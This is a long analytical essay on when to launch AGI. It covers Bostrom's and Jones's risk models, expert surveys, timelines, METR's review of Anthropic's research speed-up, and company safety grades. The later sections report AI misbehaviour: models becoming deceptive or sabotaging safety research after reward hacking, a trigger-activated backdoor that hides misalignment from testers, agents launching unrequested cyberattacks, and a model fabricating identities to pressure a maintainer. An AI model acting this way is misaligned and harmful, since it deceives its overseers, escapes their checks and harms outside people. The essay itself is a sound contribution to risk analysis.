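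The advice depends on how much faster safety work would go with an AGI in the laboratory. Nobody has measured this, and Bostrom chose his rates to illustrate the idea. His model also assumes that an AI catastrophe can happen only at launch, but a real AGI might escape during testing, or somebody might steal it. Such dangers make late pauses look worse than early ones in Gan's model. A developer also has to be willing to stop when its system is ready and its competitors are close behind. Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

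He also considers changes in the death rate during the pause. If near-AGI systems doubled it, the best pause at a 20% starting risk would shrink from 1.3 years to about half a year.

One version of the model includes safety tests and assumes that developers do not know how dangerous their AGI is. The risk might be anything from 1% to 99%, with an average of 50%. Developers run a new test each time safety work has removed another fifth of the danger, and a system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. Such tests can catch a very dangerous system, but a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone would pass a test four times out of five.

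Developers do better to launch early after a run of passed tests, and keep working after failures, than to fix a launch date in advance. In the scenario with AGI ready today, testing delays the average launch from 3.9 years to about 5 and lowers the average risk from 23% to 21%. If safety work goes faster in the later years, testing brings the launch forward from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the risk slightly, from 15% to 17%. In both cases people are better off on average, but by less than 4%, and only if developers are prepared to act on a failed test.

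### What growth alone is worth

If AI doesn't lengthen lives, the case for taking large risks with it mostly disappears. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how long people should run a hypothetical AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Americans have averaged 2% growth for 150 years. Jones says he made up the 1% risk to illustrate the trade-off.

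The answer depends on how much a year of life is worth compared with a year's consumption. American estimates put a year of life at about $250,000, and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year, so the ratio is roughly 6. One more year of AI raises consumption by 10% but also brings a 1% chance of death. Because life is worth about six times consumption, that risk is equivalent to a 6% loss of consumption, so the gain is initially larger. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. They should stop using AI when the ratio reaches 10, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

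How soon that happens depends on a number economists call gamma (γ), which measures how fast extra consumption loses value. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

| γ | Run the AI for | Consumption grows | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | by 57% | 4% |
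| 3 | 2.4 years | by 27% | 2% |

If the AI is twice as dangerous, with a 2% risk each year, the expected loss is 12% from the start, and people should switch it off immediately whatever the value of γ. A change of one percentage point, far smaller than the disagreement among experts about AI risk, can therefore move the best policy from accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to accepting none.

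Even unlimited wealth would justify only a modest risk of death if γ is 2 or more, because well-being then has a ceiling. In Jones's model with γ at 2, life at today's average American consumption scores 6, and life with infinite consumption scores 7. Giving up a certain 6 for a chance at 7 makes sense only if the risk of death is below one in seven, about 14%. With γ at 3, the limit is about 8%. People living on very little have more to gain from growth, so they could reasonably accept more risk than the rich.

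Jones finds that if AI cuts death rates, large existential risks can be worth taking even at the higher values of γ. Extra consumption eventually adds little to a life, but an extra healthy year can be worth as much as the one before, and extinction also takes away years. The basic arithmetic is the same as Bostrom's. If AI brought no growth but doubled people's remaining lives from 40 years to 80, the break-even risk would be 50%, before any discounting.

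Jones and Bostrom therefore disagree less than it seems from their headline numbers. If AGI would mainly make people richer, those alive today should accept at most a few percent risk of extinction. They should accept a much higher risk only if they expect AGI to extend their lives a great deal.

Simple mistakes can also make these models misleading. *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk* (Houlden, 2024) extended Jones's model to cover pauses. In August 2025, Houlden announced that an error had made the code miss the best answers, and that pausing is in fact optimal for some settings.

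In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from the roughly $10 million that American policymakers use as the value of a life. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the country produces per person in a year. Spread over two decades, that could justify spending 5% of GDP annually, if the money reduced the risk. In most of the cases he models, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile even if future generations are given no weight. In a preliminary draft, Jones compared this with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in lost activity to counter a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

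Faster safety work would help people alive today more than choosing the launch date well. If the risk in Bostrom's model starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, picking the best launch date raises the average person's chance of reaching safe AGI from 50% to 64%. If spending could make the risk fall by 50% a year, that chance would be 88%, and the wait would be less than half as long.

### Killing some to save the rest

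A footnote in Bostrom's paper allows the risk figure to mean the expected share of humanity that dies. Critics object that if only life expectancy counts, a 97% chance that everyone dies is as good as a certainty that 97% of people die so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Almost anyone would call the second option monstrous, yet the first is worse for anyone who cares at all about the future, because in the second the surviving 3% could have children. The objection also applies to the more moderate models, where launching at a 19% risk would be equivalent to killing about 1.5 billion people for the benefit of the rest.

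Defenders have two good replies. First, the 97% is the point at which life expectancy breaks even, and Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Second, exposing everyone, including oneself, to the same danger is different from picking out victims and killing them. A surgeon may perform a risky operation but may not kill one patient to save five others. But neither reply answers the stronger half of the objection, which is that the loss of all later generations shouldn't count for nothing.

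### Children and posterity

Bostrom does consider people's love for their families. Old people may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, and young people may want an earlier one for their parents' sake, but he expects these preferences to roughly cancel out. This is plausible for people who already exist. By the basic formula, at a 20% risk, a newborn with 73 years ahead would want to wait nearly six years, while the average person would want to wait eight months.

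Bostrom's short waits depend on giving no weight to people not yet born, which few parents would accept. Giving them even a little weight makes the wait longer. Suppose people would sacrifice a tenth of their own life expectancy for all future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, they could then wait almost 11 years, and the risk at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%.

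In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Decker defends leaving future generations out of the calculation. He argues that everyone alive is going to die anyway, so extinction only changes the timing of deaths that were already coming, and the dead don't mind being dead. He also argues that almost any change to the present alters who gets conceived, so there is no definite group of future people whose interests could be weighed against ours. Decker accepts that some safety work is worthwhile, but he would choose building AGI at a substantial risk of extinction over stopping AI completely.

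His argument undercuts itself because AGI could only postpone death. Even people with 1,400-year lives would eventually die. If the timing of a death matters little, AGI would do little for people alive today. If it matters a lot, killing eight billion people decades early would be a catastrophe, and calling it a reshuffle doesn't change that. The point about identity is more serious, and philosophers have argued over it for decades. But it would also excuse leaving a ruined planet to our descendants, which most people think would be wrong whoever those descendants turned out to be.

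### Other routes to longer life

The comparison between 40 years and 1,400 assumes that people get no radical life extension unless someone launches AGI. If ordinary research or partial AI raised the average person's remaining life to 100 years, the best delay before launch would grow from eight months to almost nine years at a 20% risk, and from about nine years to 17 years at a 50% risk.

Bostrom acknowledges that if people became confident that a treatment arriving within five years would slow age-related decline by 90%, it might make sense to wait 50 years to launch AGI. Most people would still be alive, and their risk of dying during the wait would be lower than their current risk over ten years. But he doubts that near-AGI systems would lower death rates quickly, because new treatments have to go through clinical trials and then reach billions of people.

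He never estimates how likely such a treatment is, though few things would change his results more. In his main tables, he effectively treats the chance as zero. That is too low if partial AI keeps improving at anything like its recent pace, and it makes rushing look better than it should.

The models also oversimplify what happens after a launch. A failed launch might leave people alive in conditions worse than death, such as permanent subjection to whoever controlled the AI, and a score of zero is too high for that. On the other hand, Bostrom points out that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, in which case people could tolerate a higher chance of misalignment. A successful launch might also benefit only some people. If one person in ten got the long life and the rest gained nothing, the average would be 176 years, but nine in ten would have faced the risk for no benefit.

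### Who gets to decide

The mathematician Olle Häggström has long admired Bostrom's work but finds this paper reckless. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström accuses him of setting up a motte-and-bailey, which means advancing a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. Here the bold claim is that humanity should hurry, and the modest one is that hurrying follows if only existing people count. Häggström holds Bostrom responsible for publishing this half of the analysis first and leaving future generations for a later paper that may never appear.

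Bostrom states his restriction clearly, and working out what one moral view implies is normal philosophy. But more people will hear a slogan like "swift to harbor" than will learn the assumptions behind it, and hurried readers may well take it as advice.

Häggström also doubts that Bostrom's calculations reflect what living people want. He suggests that most ordinary people, if asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for a thousand-year life, would reject the question rather than name even 1%. Decker is just as sure that people would take a gamble of this kind, but neither offers survey evidence. Häggström considers it a bad kind of paternalism to impose a large risk of death on people because they would want it if they thought more clearly.

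Häggström's strongest point concerns consent, which Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss. A heart patient can refuse an operation, but an AGI launch would affect everyone at once, including children and people who had said no. Häggström concedes that requiring unanimous agreement would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom's models could help people decide how to vote, as survival statistics help a patient decide about surgery. But they can't replace the vote, particularly when the best launch date for a frail 85-year-old is more than a decade too early for a teenager.

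## What experts estimate, and how far to trust them

In Bostrom's basic model, if safety work cuts the risk of extinction by 10% a year, launching AGI immediately is best when that risk is below about 19%, and waiting is best when it is higher. Expert estimates fall on both sides of 19%, with the typical AI researcher at about 5% and some well-known safety researchers at 50%. The disagreement matters less for humanity as a whole, because a long wait is best at either estimate. With a background risk of 0.1% a year, the best wait is 16 years at 5% and 38 years at 50%.

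Few experts have estimated the chance that AGI would kill everyone if developers launched it today, which is the number the models use. Most estimate the chance of a catastrophe by some date, which allows for AGI arriving late or never and for any safety work done first. Someone who says 5% by 2100 may think a launch today would be much more dangerous.

### What AI researchers say

In 2023, the research group AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals. About 15% of them (2,778 people) took the survey, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. One question asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, but the average was 16.2% because a minority gave much higher figures. Three similar questions had medians of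 5% or 10%. Depending on the question, 38% to 51% of respondents put the chance of such an outcome at 10% or more, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* said the survey may have leaned towards alarm, for instance because worried people might have been keener to answer. AI Impacts has a good reply. Its invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and 95% of the people who answered a first question finished the survey. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%.

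That last fact rules out one bias in the survey, but it also makes the 5% less reliable as a forecast, because many of the respondents had barely considered the question. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a smaller survey, found that the experts least familiar with basic ideas in AI safety were also the least concerned. Learning about the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may be more likely to read them.

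AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025. The 2023 figures come from people who had not seen anything like today's systems.

### How much the question matters

Small changes in a question's wording can greatly change experts' answers. In the AI Impacts survey, researchers gave a median date of 2047 for AI that could match people at their work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that the median was more than 69 years later when the question asked about the full automation of labour. The two events differ somewhat, but hardly enough to explain such a large gap.

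The Forecasting Research Institute found a far bigger effect among the general public. People who gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median answer of 5%. Others saw examples of rare events, such as being struck by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was roughly 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower, according to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025). Experts are probably less easily swayed, since many already had a view. But without a similar test on experts, nobody knows how much of their 5% comes from the percentage scale.

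Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked the audience a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question before it began. The median answer was around 50%, ten times the researchers' figure. People who choose to attend such an event are not a random sample of any wider group. Surveys of AI safety staff have a similar problem, since these people chose their careers partly because they thought the danger was real.

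### Specialists against superforecasters

The institute ran a tournament in 2022 to get more careful answers than a survey can. It included 89 experts on various global risks and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-term predictions, mostly about politics and economics. They forecast alone, then argued in teams and revised their numbers over several months. The institute paid for accuracy and for persuasive written reasons. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet, so for distant dates the institute rewarded people who correctly predicted what the other forecasters would say.

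Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, gives these median forecasts for AI:

| Event | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive, by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |
| Human extinction by 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 6% | 1% |

The last row comes from a follow-up survey and is the closest to an estimate of transition risk, though it still assumes decades to prepare.

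Few people changed their minds after months of argument. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a later project in which 22 people who disagreed about AI worked together on the question. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group at 0.12%.

Selection probably explains part of the gap between the groups. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of superforecasters. A commenter on Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* noted that experts were much more likely to drop out (51% against 19%). Only about 30 of the experts were AI specialists.

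Superforecasters predicted AI progress badly, and less accurately than specialists, despite their better reputation for accuracy. They gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while specialists gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the actual outcomes, and specialists 24.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

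Over all 38 questions with known answers, which also covered climate technology and weapons, the specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The institute found no clear link between a person's accuracy on those questions and their view of long-term risk, so we can't conclude that the specialists are also right about extinction. But the superforecasters' mistake suggests that their headline figure is too low by their own reasoning, because they more than quadrupled it when they assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070.

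People who worry about AI can forecast its progress well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group of forecasters, three-quarters of whom gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to something extremely bad. Their median predictions for 2025 scores on tests of AI research skill were mostly accurate. But predicting next year's test scores is a very different skill from predicting an AI takeover, and nobody has a track record of predicting takeovers.

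### The newest panel

The institute now runs a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, of computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in the industry, along with superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026 it asked about a catastrophe, caused by AI, in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. The experts' median answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves:

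| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) compares a slow scenario, in which AI is a capable assistant, with a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. Their agreement supports the worry about reaching AGI unprepared, but it is opinion, because the panel hasn't observed either scenario.

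They thought smaller disasters were much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Superforecasters said 70%, and the public only 35%. The causes they named most often were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, neither of which requires AGI.

The Forecasting Research Institute has also begun asking AI models for forecasts. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that in September 2026, the median forecast from four leading models was a 6% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100, two to three times the human experts' figures. An AI model had matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark that July. It is as unclear for models as it is for people whether this skill extends to unprecedented events in 2100.

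### The warnings of autumn 2026

Some of the people closest to AI safety put the risk far above these medians. Irving (2026) estimates a chance of about 50% that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI. Geoffrey Irving, who was chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, gave this estimate in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, an essay published in TIME on 3 October. He sets no deadline and doesn't claim that the figure is precise. He argues that an AI would need only four skills to kill everyone: hacking, persuasion, hiding its thoughts, and planning together with other AIs. He wants a pause now because companies already train for abilities very close to these.

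In September, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill all humans within ten years at more than 10%, as Tom's Hardware reported in *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. He considers current models low-risk, so his concern is about future models.

At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto on 9 November, Paul Christiano spoke of a "high risk" of AI takeover within three years. Christiano pioneered the training of AI from human feedback and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems with their own goals would be in charge, and that a person who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as one facing the US military. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him as thinking it "reasonably likely" that many people would die, but a takeover as he defines it need not kill everyone.

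Christiano later put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He put the risk over three years near 50% if AI companies fail to take active steps (EconoTimes, 2026, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%*). Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, an interview published on 16 November, summarises a further estimate, a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down. This last figure is the chance that AI could be capable of a takeover, while the 10% is the chance that a takeover happens.

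Christiano's estimates are hard to reconcile with the expert panel's. The panel gave a 0.3% chance of an AI catastrophe by the end of 2030, while he gives about a 50% chance of a takeover by late 2029 if the companies don't act. Both could be right only if nearly every takeover left at least 90% of people alive, or if the companies were almost certain to act. More likely, one of the estimates is badly wrong.

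Irving, Hubinger and Christiano know the technical problems better than most of the panel, which is a reason to take their arguments seriously, but their percentages are still not measurements. The press is also more likely to report a safety researcher who says 50% than one who says 1%.

### Why others think the risk is small

The most detailed case for a low estimate is in the written reasons teams gave in the 2022 tournament. Some forecasters doubted that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time because larger models might stop improving without new breakthroughs, an argument that has become much weaker since.

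Others thought that killing everyone would be extremely hard. Millions of people live in remote places, and an AI would have little reason to put effort into hunting them down. People would also fight back, and AI could strengthen defences as well as attacks. This is a fair argument against extinction, which the tournament defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors. It is a much weaker argument against a takeover, because whoever controls the world's power stations and armies doesn't need to kill everyone. This difference may explain why the AI specialists thought a catastrophe four times as likely as extinction.

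Sceptics also expected people to prevent the worst. They thought safety research would grow, AI would help with it, governments would regulate, and nobody would hand critical systems to machines they didn't trust. In 2026, some members of the expert panel similarly expected smaller disasters to force governments to act before a tenth of humanity could die. All of this is possible, but depends on warnings arriving early enough and people heeding them. The panel's own fear of AI errors in critical infrastructure suggests that we shouldn't rely on people to keep AI out of such systems.

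Even people who think the risk is small often want more work on it. When tournament participants were asked how they would spend an extra $10,000 on preventing existential disasters, both groups gave AI the largest share. Similarly, the mathematician Timothy Gowers explains in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that he agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical AI safety because he doesn't know how worried to be. If mathematicians could lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points, they would save over eight million lives on average, but it is hard to show that any particular project would lower it at all.

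### How soon AGI might come

Timelines matter because safety work needs time. If the risk is 20% today and falls by a tenth each year, it will be 18% after one year and 1.6% after 24 years.

Those two dates are close to what different forecasters expect. In April and May 2026, the median expert on the institute's panel gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a one-in-four chance of 2039 or earlier. Superforecasters said 2047. The panel's standard for AGI is high. It requires a commercial system that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

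The AI Futures Project's forecasts are much earlier. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November 2026, every author thought AI that could replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed down. Before the update, even the author who expected it soonest had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The authors also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028. They moved their forecasts earlier mainly because they estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company.

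The different definitions can't explain a gap of more than 20 years, and one early result suggests that the panel may underestimate how fast AI will progress. Its experts expected that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) records that on 8 May METR, a group that tests AI systems, reported a model at 3.1 hours, close to that forecast with more than seven months of the year left. The panel also answered before the autumn's mathematical results.

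The AI Futures Project may still be wrong. Its forecast moved by more than a year in a single update, and it relies on evidence from one company. But expecting AGI too early does much less harm than expecting it too late, because a developer or government that plans for 2050 and gets AGI in 2028 will have done almost none of the safety work it was counting on.

### The chance of no AGI, and what it would cost

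Very few people have estimated the chance of never reaching AGI. The panel's 80% leaves a 20% chance that, by 2100, most of its members won't agree that AGI exists. But the 20% also covers a long delay or a dispute over definitions, so the chance of never reaching AGI should be lower. It also doesn't distinguish between a ban, a technical dead end and a collapse of civilisation.

Estimates of the background risk are a little better. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the chance of extinction from all causes by 2100 at 1%, of which AI made up 0.38 percentage points. Subtracting the AI risk leaves 0.62%, or about 0.008% a year, which is less than a tenth of the 0.1% in the worked example for humanity. If the transition risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, this lower background risk would lengthen the best wait from 29 years to about 53.

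The panel has also forecast the benefits of AI, though it compared rapid progress with slow progress, not AGI with no AGI. The median expert expects tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 if progress is rapid and 1.65 million if it is slow. American life expectancy, now 79, would reach 95 by 2100 with rapid progress and 85 with slow, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

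Ten extra years is a huge gain by historical standards, but far less than the 1,400-year lives in Bostrom's model. If a successful launch raised the average person's remaining life only from 40 years to 50, the highest risk worth taking to have AGI now rather than never would drop from 97% to 20%. The best wait at a 20% risk would grow from eight months to almost 16 years. Bostrom could fairly answer that the panel was not forecasting superintelligence that cures ageing. Still, his short waits depend on a far larger medical gain than the median expert expects, even if AI surpasses the best humans by 2030.

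Experts also expect less economic growth than the 10% a year in Jones's example. The median expert expects 5% growth in advanced economies in 2050 if progress is rapid, compared with about 2% recently, and gives a one-in-ten chance of 10% or more. In Jones's model, a 1% yearly risk of extinction is as bad as losing about 6% of consumption, so 5% growth wouldn't justify running the AI for even one year.

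## How prepared developers and governments are

A developer prepared for AGI would see it coming early enough to act. It could make the system reliably do what its makers intended, give outsiders good evidence of that, and withhold the system if the evidence was too weak. A prepared government would know enough to check the evidence and have the legal power to stop a launch.

Being ready doesn't require zero risk. In the worked example for humanity, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 0.9%. But nobody has a test that can distinguish a 0.9% risk of catastrophe from a 5% one, so a developer trying to follow this rule would not know when to launch.

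### How fast the models are improving

Outsiders usually see only the models that companies release, but from 12 August to 29 October 2026 Anthropic let METR study its data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff and included about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR received no payment except free use of Anthropic's released models. It saw scores for unreleased models but did not try those models itself.

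In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, whose answers are easy to check. The team would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

The evidence METR could publish is weaker than the headline suggests. It comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But Brinsa explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers'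 models lowers the estimate to 1.4. If Anthropic's progress was unusually slow before October 2025, ordinary progress afterwards would also look like acceleration.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it said the evidence could help other developers go faster. The reason is believable, but readers have to trust METR on the stronger conclusion. METR has been willing to criticise Anthropic, finding in May that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research (METR, 2026). But METR needs the companies' permission to look inside them, and it acknowledges that it could lose access if it criticises redactions.

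METR guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause. But Anthropic's staff disagree about how much of the speed-up comes from AI, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

If AI is doubling the overall pace, it must be speeding up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026) estimates how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (She works at METR but had no part in the assessment.) Models improve through better algorithms and more computing power. If the two used to contribute equally, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If those matter equally, the rate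 of discovery grows with the square root of the labour, so tripling the rate takes nine times the labour. Cotra's range is four to nine times, which she raises to about ten because the easy discoveries run out sooner.

In internal emoji polls, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about twelve times. METR treats the polls as very loose evidence, so their match with Cotra's figure doesn't confirm much. Her calculation is also sensitive to the assumed rate of progress. If progress is only 1.3 times as fast as before, the same steps imply that researchers are working about two and a half times as fast.

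In Cotra's naive extrapolation, each gain speeds up the next and AI reaches superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads the assessment as finding no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check this finding, on which the extrapolation most depends. METR also found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model.

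### A threshold that was hard to see

Anthropic has had trouble telling whether it has crossed the warning threshold in its own safety policy. The threshold is progress at twice the normal pace, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase. In August the company publicly reported that the acceleration was below a factor of two. The private version of the same report gave a central estimate just under two, and METR calculated 1.97 from its figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judges it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

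Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing changed quickly. On 26 October the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had happened before. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, as Zinner recounts in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026).

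Counting expectations is sensible because benchmarks show faster progress only after the research behind it is finished. But Anthropic has not published the forecasts it relied on, and crossing the line does not stop development. The company plans to record critical AI-development work, use AI to watch for suspicious behaviour by people and other AI systems, and assess alignment regularly. It also recommends stricter measures for the industry as a whole, but says it cannot commit to following them on its own.

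Faster progress leaves less time for safety work. AI could offset this by speeding up safety research just as much, but so far it seems to help less there. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Two tasks are limited evidence, but designing good tests is a large part of safety work, and it depends on the kind of judgement that current models lack.

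### An experiment in training gone wrong

One experiment shows how badly developers can misjudge the effects of training a model. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning it. They then asked the model eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

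Another AI model graded the trained model's answers and classed about 20% of them as misaligned. These included a claim that AIs should enslave humans and dangerous advice to a bored user. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the same questions. On a wider set of questions that the researchers had chosen in advance, the trained model's rate was about 6%.

Models trained on secure code stayed well behaved, so the extra coding practice did not cause the misalignment. The researchers then kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. Those models stayed well behaved too, so the damage must have come from the original context, in which the assistant appeared to be deceiving someone. The researchers also trained models to go along with harmful requests. These models accepted more such requests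 than the insecure-code models did but gave far fewer misaligned answers to the open questions, which suggests that training on insecure code did more than weaken the habit of refusing.

In the version most worrying for anyone who tests AI, the researchers trained a model to write insecure code only when a certain marker appeared in the request. The model then misbehaved on unrelated questions when the marker was present but almost never when it was missing, so a tester who didn't know about the marker would have passed the model.

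The effect varied a lot between models. It was about 5% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, but about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, in the version of the study that *Nature* published in 2026.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) gives a partial explanation. It identifies patterns of activity inside the model that are also strong when the model processes the words of morally dubious characters. Strengthening the main pattern made the model misbehave, and weakening it reduced the misbehaviour. On this account, the model learns to act like the sort of character who would slip somebody bad code, and who would behave badly in other ways too. Training on a few hundred good examples was enough to reverse the misbehaviour.

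Something similar can happen in more realistic training. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, describes a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks and then became deceptive and willing to sabotage safety research. When the training instructions told the model that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. This fits the result with the security class, where the apparent purpose of the code mattered more than the code itself.

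No company would deliberately release a model trained like Betley's, and its 20% rate of misbehavior doesn't apply to ordinary chatbots. The remedies are real progress, but they came after the discovery, which surprised researchers. A developer of AGI might not get the chance to fix such a problem after discovering it.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, still took the incident as a warning, because equally misaligned but more capable agents could do catastrophic damage. He feared that such agents might exist within six to twelve months.

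Amodei runs a competitor of OpenAI, but he acknowledges similar, less severe incidents at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny reports one case in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 invented identities during a British government test and used them to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The testers found no evidence of harm. A few incidents cannot show how often agents behave like this, but they show that leading developers cannot yet reliably constrain systems well short of AGI.

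### What companies have put in place

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies on their safety practices. For the July edition, the institute collected public documents and the companies' survey answers until 3 June. Seven experts then graded each company in six domains covering 37 indicators.

Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, as Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The grades by domain, from the Future of Life Institute, show where the companies are weakest:

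| Domain | Indicators | Best grade | Companies with an F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | 10 | B+ | 0 |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | B | 4 |
| Current harms | 9 | B− | 2 |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | B− | 2 |
| Risk assessment | 6 | C+ | 4 |
| Existential safety | 4 | D+ | 6 |

The companies' worst grades by far are in existential safety, the domain closest to the dangers of AGI. They also got only Ds and Fs for it in the previous edition, according to Tech Brew's *AI labs score poor marks in safety group's latest report card* (2025), so they showed little improvement over seven months.

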